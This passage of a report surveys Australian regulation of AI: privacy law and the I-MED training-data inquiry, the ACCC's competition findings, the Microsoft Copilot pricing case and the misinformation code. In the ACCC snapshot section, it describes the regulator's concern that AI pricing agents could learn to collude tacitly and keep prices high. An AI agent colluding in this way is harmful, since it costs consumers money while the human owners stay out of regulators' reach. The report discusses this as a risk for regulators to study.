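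The OAIC recommends as best practice that organisations keep personal information, especially sensitive information, out of public chatbots. The Act doesn't ban this, though entering someone's details without consent or an exception can breach APP 6. The OAIC's *GenAI tools in the workplace*, from December 2025, gives a fictional case based on a real data breach notification. As Bright Law's *GenAI and privacy case study* describes it, an insurance employee breaks company policy by uploading a customer's financial hardship application to ChatGPT for a summary. The application contains details of the customer's health and family, so the company has disclosed sensitive information without consent. The company had allowed staff to use their own accounts on public AI tools, which suggests that a written policy is weak protection when those tools are the easiest to reach.

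### I-MED and the record of enforcement

The clearest test of the OAIC's approach to training data involves diagnostic rather than generative AI. I-MED is Australia's largest diagnostic imaging network, with 250 clinics. In September 2024 the media reported that it had given patients' scans to Annalise.ai, then its joint venture with the health technology company Harrison.ai, to train software that helps doctors read medical images. The OAIC opened preliminary inquiries the next day.

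The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published on 31 July 2025, confirms that I-MED shared fewer than 30 million patient studies (complete imaging sessions) and a similar number of diagnostic reports with Annalise.ai between April 2020 and January 2022. I-MED did not tell patients or ask for their consent, and argued that it did not need to because the data no longer identified anyone. It had replaced names and patient numbers with coded values, shifted dates at random, grouped unusual cases and blacked out text on the scans. Its contract prohibited Annalise.ai from trying to identify patients or passing the data on.

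Kind accepted the argument and closed the inquiries without further action. OAIC staff found no identifiable information in the samples that the companies supplied. The process had failed in a very small number of cases, which Annalise.ai reported and the companies corrected. Some risk of re-identification remained, but Kind considered it low enough.

InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* described the result as clearing the company of wrongdoing, but the OAIC did not go that far. It said that its report was not an endorsement and that it could still investigate. The case supports de-identification as a practical option for companies like the furniture retailer, though I-MED did much more than search for names. The outcome may also trouble patients who care more about being asked for consent than about whether strangers can identify them.

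In October 2024, Kind was considering action against several companies over AI training, according to InnovationAus' *Australia's privacy tsar sets sights on AI training*. She described the work as at a "pre-investigation phase". The known results for generative AI are modest. When some Australian Facebook users received notices about AI training on their data, the OAIC contacted Meta, which blamed a technical fault and said the notices related to other countries. When regulators abroad acted on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, the OAIC kept to its existing priorities. It also proposed a resolution on personal data in AI training, which the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, passed in September 2025.

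The OAIC's *Media centre* lists no enforcement action over generative AI between late July and early November 2026, though investigations may be under way in private. Canadian regulators have gone further in public. In May 2026 they reported on how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. They had identified several privacy concerns, and the company changed some of its practices, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026). A month later the federal commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken privacy law by launching the Grok image generator without proper safeguards against sexualised deepfakes.

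### Who and what the Act fails to reach

The Privacy Act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, but it covers health service providers and businesses that trade in personal information whatever their size. A small start-up that pays for a dataset about identifiable people may therefore fall under the Act, while one that scrapes similar material for free may not, which is hard to defend as policy. Anti-money-laundering reforms that began on 1 July 2026 narrowed the exemption somewhat by bringing under the Act small law firms, estate agents and others that must now verify their clients. The OAIC expected about 120,000 newly regulated entities and received no extra money to regulate them.

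The law covers foreign companies that have an Australian link, such as carrying on business in the country. Providing a digital platform to Australians will generally be enough, so the large chatbot companies would struggle to argue that they are exempt. The law would be harder to apply to a foreign laboratory that scraped Australian websites but offered nothing to Australians. Even where the law applies, the OAIC may have to seek records held overseas, a problem DP-REG raised in 2023.

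Personal information is also hard to remove once a model has been trained on it. A developer can delete a person's file from a dataset, but training spreads what the model learned from that file across a vast number of numerical settings. Mondaq's *Privacy and AI* notes that extracting the record may be impossible. The developer could retrain the model without the file, which is expensive, or add a filter that blocks certain answers but leaves the underlying information in place. Whether a filter satisfies the duty to correct personal information depends on APP 13, one of the principles the guide does not cover.

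### Reforms in force and in draft

Parliament passed a first set of privacy reforms in 2024. Since June 2025, people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy without going through the OAIC. The OAIC also gained the power to issue infringement and compliance notices, which are quicker than court action. It announced its first use of them on 3 December (OAIC, 2026).

The part most relevant to AI begins on 10 December 2026. It covers computer programs that use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that an organisation's privacy policy will have to list the kinds of information and decisions involved, and distinguish decisions a program makes alone from those it contributes to.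 The duty applies to every such decision made from that date, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

A chatbot that gives out delivery times would probably fall outside these rules. A language model that summarises loan applications could fall within them, even if a bank employee makes the final decision, because the employee may rely heavily on the summary. Differential pricing and targeted job advertisements, both raised in the OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), are among the harder cases. The OAIC published resources on the new duty on 30 September, leaving organisations about ten weeks to prepare. The rules require disclosure in a general policy, so a rejected loan applicant could learn that the bank uses software for such decisions but not why the bank turned them down.

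A second set of reforms is still in draft. The government released the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill on 31 August 2026 and took submissions until 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) cites AI as one reason for the changes, which include a test of whether a company handles information fairly and reasonably, and a right to have personal information erased.

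The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had taken a different position in August 2025, opposing a right to erasure and proposing to let companies meet their privacy obligations by acting in people's best interests. Kind called that proposal "unworkable" if it allowed companies to withhold basic protections, and the OAIC supported the fair and reasonable test. For AI training, that test would shift attention from the wording of an old privacy notice to whether the use itself is acceptable, which seems a better question for the retailer's transcripts. A right to erasure would be fairly simple to apply to those transcripts, but much harder to apply once a developer had trained a model on them.

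## The ACCC's inquiry reports and the ACMA's oversight of the misinformation code

The OAIC applied existing law, but the ACCC spent five years examining whether competition and consumer laws could deal with large digital platforms, and concluded that they could not. In 2020 the Treasurer directed the ACCC to run the Digital Platform Services Inquiry (DPSI), and it reported to the government every six months until March 2025. When it released the last of the ten reports, the ACCC noted that they had covered subjects including app stores, private messaging, social media and online marketplaces.

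In an inquiry, the ACCC can survey consumers, take submissions, and require companies to supply information. It can also call a practice harmful without proving, as it must in court, that anyone broke the law. But an inquiry produces only recommendations, and the government can take as long as it likes to respond.

### AI in the 2023 and 2024 reports

The ACCC's inquiry began two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it took up AI late. The September 2023 report, published that November, covered how the largest platforms expand from one market into others, including AI. The main concern was that expansion in general can leave less room for small firms and young technologies if a platform promotes its own products over rivals' or exploits data that only it holds.

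The September 2024 report, published on 4 December, returned to search engines and examined how generative AI was affecting them. The ACCC found that AI had brought written summaries, conversational searching and new ways of ranking results, and had given new companies a way into the market, but that its effect on competition had so far appeared limited. Google and Microsoft both had established search engines and worked at several levels of the AI industry, so they could build the technology into their existing services. The ACCC was also unsure how AI would affect search quality, since it might make search more relevant and efficient but make reliable, verifiable information harder to find.

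### What Australians told the ACCC

The last report, the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry* (2025), has a long chapter on generative AI. The ACCC completed the report in March 2025 and released it on 23 June. Much of the Australian evidence comes from a survey of people aged 14 and over, which Lonergan Research carried out in October and November 2024.

In that survey, 84% of people had heard of at least one generative AI tool, and 59% of those had used one in the previous six months. Among people who knew of such tools, 82% of those aged 14 to 29 had used one, compared with 31% of those aged 65 and over. Searching for information was among the most common uses, reported by 39% of users, so people were already using chatbots for some of what search engines do. Only 6% of ChatGPT users had a subscription.

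Of respondents, 96% had at least one concern about generative AI. The most common were misuse by scammers and the privacy of personal information, at 65% each. These figures probably overstate how much people worry from day to day, because 35% said they did not really know what "generative artificial intelligence" meant and another 9% had never heard of it. On data, 83% thought companies should get consent before training AI on consumer data, and 89% thought Meta should let Australians opt out, as it does for users in the European Union. Meta had said it would not offer an opt-out because Australian privacy law did not require one.

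The ACCC was blunter about training data than the OAIC had been. It wrote that developers scrape so much from the internet that it did not seem practicable for all of them to comply with their privacy obligations.

The ACCC also bought data on app use. In October 2024, Australians who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, spent an average of an hour and 45 minutes a day on it. ChatGPT had the next highest average, at nine minutes. The ACCC did not pursue this finding, but it helps explain why Parliament later worried about children's attachment to chatbots.

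### How a large platform could come to control AI

The ACCC described three layers in how companies build and sell AI: infrastructure (chips and data centres), foundation models (large general-purpose models), and the applications people use. These layers matter for competition because a company that is strong in one can use that strength in the next. Google, Amazon and Microsoft work in all three.

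Computing power is the most expensive input. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, charged US$30,000 to US$40,000 for each of its latest chips, and by October 2024 it had sold its whole supply for the following year. By one estimate, Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's previous-generation chips in 2024. Most developers can't buy on that scale, so they rent computing power from cloud companies that may also be their rivals, as DP-REG noted in 2023. A cloud provider could favour its own models when capacity is short.

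It is harder to assess whether access to data is a barrier to new developers. Amazon and others told the ACCC that it was no real barrier, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had trained successful models without large private collections. But website owners have begun to block scrapers, so a company starting now may have less data to collect than earlier developers had. Publishers will sell licences, usually at a high price. A platform that already holds billions of posts or messages needs fewer licences, to the extent that privacy law lets it use that data.

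Large platforms also have an advantage in distribution. Meta can offer a chatbot to everyone who opens WhatsApp, which had almost three billion monthly users worldwide in June 2024, while a start-up has to build its own audience. Usage may then improve the product, because developers can learn from what people type. If this effect is strong, an early lead will tend to grow, and the market could "tip", leaving one or two companies with nearly all the customers.

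Partnerships may strengthen or weaken these advantages. Microsoft had reportedly invested up to US$13 billion in OpenAI and was its only cloud provider until January 2025, after which it kept a right of first refusal over new capacity. Amazon had invested US$8 billion in Anthropic, which had to use Amazon as its main cloud provider and train future models on Amazon's chips. Google had invested US$3 billion in Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission studied these three partnerships and found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. An investor can thus get some of its money back as revenue, and it gains some influence over a possible rival.

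Microsoft answered that partnerships let companies enter a field they could not afford to enter alone. That is true of Anthropic and OpenAI, which might never have trained their largest models without their partners' money. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five such deals to see whether they were mergers, and closed all five inquiries. But it had also counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same small group of companies. Even if each deal looks harmless on its own, together they could leave a developer with no independent partner to choose.

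The last step concerns what a company does with its position. The ACCC was mainly worried about three practices:

- **Tying:** a company supplies one product only if the customer also takes another. Suppose a dominant phone maker built its AI assistant into the operating system, so that nobody could have the phone without it.
- **Bundling:** a company sells products only as a package, or charges less for the package than for the parts.
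- **Self-preferencing:** a company favours its own products over rivals' on a service it runs. An online marketplace's chatbot might recommend the marketplace's own kettle to a shopper whom another brand would suit better.

None of these practices is always harmful, and many people like having an assistant built into their phone. They cause harm when a company with market power uses them to keep rivals from reaching enough customers to compete, and can then raise prices or let quality slip. Self-preferencing by a chatbot may be especially hard to detect because the shopper sees one recommendation and not the products the chatbot left out.

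The ACCC did not find that any of this was happening in Australia. It wrote that it would need further analysis before reaching conclusions about competition in generative AI, and no submission identified a specific case in Australia of a company unduly restricting switching or stopping AI products from working together. The chapter relies heavily on regulators in Britain, Europe, the United States and Japan. It is best read as a list of things to watch for, and the list is fairly persuasive because the ACCC had already seen the same companies behave in these ways in older markets.

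### Whether AI could unsettle the incumbents

There is also a good case that smaller firms can challenge large ones in AI. OpenAI was a fairly small company when it released ChatGPT, which forced Google and Microsoft to respond. The ACCC accepted that newer or smaller firms had driven some of the main innovations in AI.

DeepSeek's low training cost is weaker evidence that entry can be cheap than it first seemed. In December 2024 the company released a model that reportedly matched those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it put the cost of the main training run at under US$5.6 million. Press reports had put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at over US$100 million. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out research, staff and equipment, so it is a better guide to the cost of repeating a training run than to the cost of building a company like DeepSeek. Analysts estimated the full cost of developing its next model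 at US$2.6 billion.

Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, may do more for competition. A small Australian company can build a legal or medical assistant on one without training its own. But this mostly helps competition in the application layer, and the model's developer can set conditions. Meta's licence prohibited people from using Llama 3 to improve other large language models and required very large services to ask for permission. Developers can also stop releasing their models openly once they have a following.

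The two arguments are compatible, because a newcomer can make the best model and still depend on an incumbent for computing power and customers. ChatGPT changed how people look for information, but the ACCC still found in its search report that the established companies were well placed. Whether AI weakens their position probably depends less on who develops the next model than on whether that developer can reach the public without their help.

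### The recommendations and the government's response

The ACCC's main recommendation, made in its 2022 report on regulatory reform, was a digital competition regime under which it could make binding codes of conduct for particular kinds of service, such as app stores. Each code would apply only to platforms designated as powerful enough to harm competition, and could deal with tying, self-preferencing and obstacles to switching. The ACCC argued that court cases take too long, and that a platform that loses one can often change its conduct slightly and achieve much the same result.

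| Recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| A digital competition regime | Supported it in principle in December 2023; consulted on a design from December 2024 to February 2025 |
| A general ban on unfair trading practices, such as designs that trick people into subscriptions | Consulted on changes to the Australian Consumer Law in late 2024; announced in March 2025 that it would also consult on protection for small businesses |
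| Action on scams, harmful apps, fake reviews and disputes with platforms | Funded a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023; passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025; asked industry to write voluntary standards for handling disputes |
| Continued monitoring of new technology, including generative AI | Had not yet created the competition regime that would contain this function |

The government also introduced penalties for unfair contract terms in November 2023. It has moved fastest on scams, where the victims are easy to identify and few companies will argue against action. The competition regime would change how some of the world's largest companies do business. The ACCC still described it as "proposed" in December 2025, two years after the government supported it in principle.

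The ACCC wanted the regime, which Parliament has yet to create, to begin with app stores, mobile operating systems and advertising technology. It wanted only to monitor generative AI, using compulsory powers to gather information. That seems right given how little it had established about AI in Australia. A code for app stores and operating systems could still help AI companies, for example by stopping a phone maker from shutting out rival assistants.

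### The December 2025 snapshot

The ACCC published an update on AI nine months after finishing the inquiry. By then, companies had released better foundation models and made progress with AI agents. The ACCC had noted in its final report that few companies had launched a robust agent, but in the update it expected agents to change how people search the internet and deal with businesses.

The ACCC raised the possibility that AI agents could collude even if nobody had intended or programmed them to. For example, if two petrol stations each let an agent set prices, each agent might learn that a price cut only provokes another, and both might settle on a high price without exchanging a message. Drivers would pay as much as they would under a cartel, but a regulator might struggle to show that the owners had agreed on anything.

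The ACCC also repeated its concern that as platforms build AI into services people already use, customers may become less willing to switch and new companies may find it harder to enter the market. It was watching "acquihires" too, which are deals made mainly to hire another firm's staff.

The consumer risks were more immediate. Some "ghost websites", which pose as local businesses, use AI-generated pictures to look credible, and some sellers use AI to make their products look better than they are. AI can also write fake reviews in bulk and make scams more convincing. The law already prohibits most of this, but the people responsible are hard to find and can set up a new site faster than the ACCC can investigate the old one.

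### The Microsoft case

The ACCC's most prominent AI case is about a price rise for Microsoft 365. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Australian versions of Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, the subscriptions that include Word and Excel. It raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

Microsoft told subscribers about this in two emails and a blog post. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, these gave subscribers the impression that they had to either accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan, which kept the existing features at the old price without Copilot, but subscribers saw it only after they had begun to cancel.

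The ACCC's final report had described these complaints in a short passage on how bundling can mislead consumers, but made no finding. The ACCC's investigators also drew on reports from the public and discussions on Reddit. On 27 October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft Corporation and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court, alleging that they had misled about 2.7 million customers and that Microsoft had deliberately hidden the Classic plan.

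The ACCC is asking for penalties, redress for customers and other orders. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if the court cannot determine that benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach period. If all 2.7 million customers had renewed for a year at the higher price, Microsoft would have collected roughly A$108 million to A$135 million extra. The actual amount must be lower because some customers cancelled or found the Classic plan.

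Microsoft admits the price rises and accepts that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned the Classic plan. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the main arguments in Microsoft's defence. Microsoft says Copilot was an ordinary improvement because software subscribers expect the product to keep changing. It calls the Classic plan a "retention offer", a temporary product for people about to leave, and says it had no duty to advertise the plan to everyone. It also points out that the emails told people how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and that it described the Classic plan online in January 2025.

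Maddocks thinks Microsoft will have a difficult task, and its reasoning is convincing. A company doesn't have to list every offer each time it writes to a customer. But if it appears to be setting out the customer's choices, leaving out the cheapest one can make a true statement misleading. A later blog post does little to help customers who read only the email. Microsoft's argument about retention offers is stronger, because companies often reserve discounts for customers who threaten to leave. It would be stronger still if the Classic plan had been a new discount, but the plan was in substance what subscribers already had.

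The Federal Court had not decided the case by 20 July 2026. Later that month, the UK's CMA was investigating similar conduct (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

In court, the ACCC can seek money for the people affected, which it could not obtain through an inquiry report. But the case covers only what Microsoft told its customers. If the ACCC wins, Microsoft could still combine Copilot with Word and charge more for the package, provided it was open about the alternatives. The ACCC has not asked the court to decide the competition law question of whether such a bundle keeps rival AI assistants out of the market.

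### The ACMA and the misinformation code

An earlier ACCC inquiry, which ended in 2019, led the government to ask industry to write a code on false information online. DIGI, an association of technology companies, launched the code in February 2021. Companies that sign it report each year on what they do about misinformation (false and potentially harmful content) and disinformation (content that people spread deceptively). The ACMA reviews how well the code works.

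The misinformation code predates ChatGPT, so the ACMA asked industry to consider whether the code adequately covered generative AI. Industry changed the reporting guidelines in response. Better reports may show what companies are doing about AI-generated falsehoods, but they don't require companies to do more.

In September 2024 the government introduced a bill that would have let the ACMA demand information from platforms, register enforceable codes and write standards where the codes failed, much as eSafety does. Opponents feared that platforms would remove lawful opinions to avoid fines. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the government could not find enough votes in the Senate and abandoned it in November 2024.

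In 2026 the code is still voluntary. A company can decline to sign it, and the ACMA can't fine a signatory that breaks its commitments. If someone posted an AI-generated video that falsely showed a candidate announcing she had withdrawn from an election, the ACMA could not use the code to order its removal. Unless the video broke a law, the platform would decide whether to remove it.
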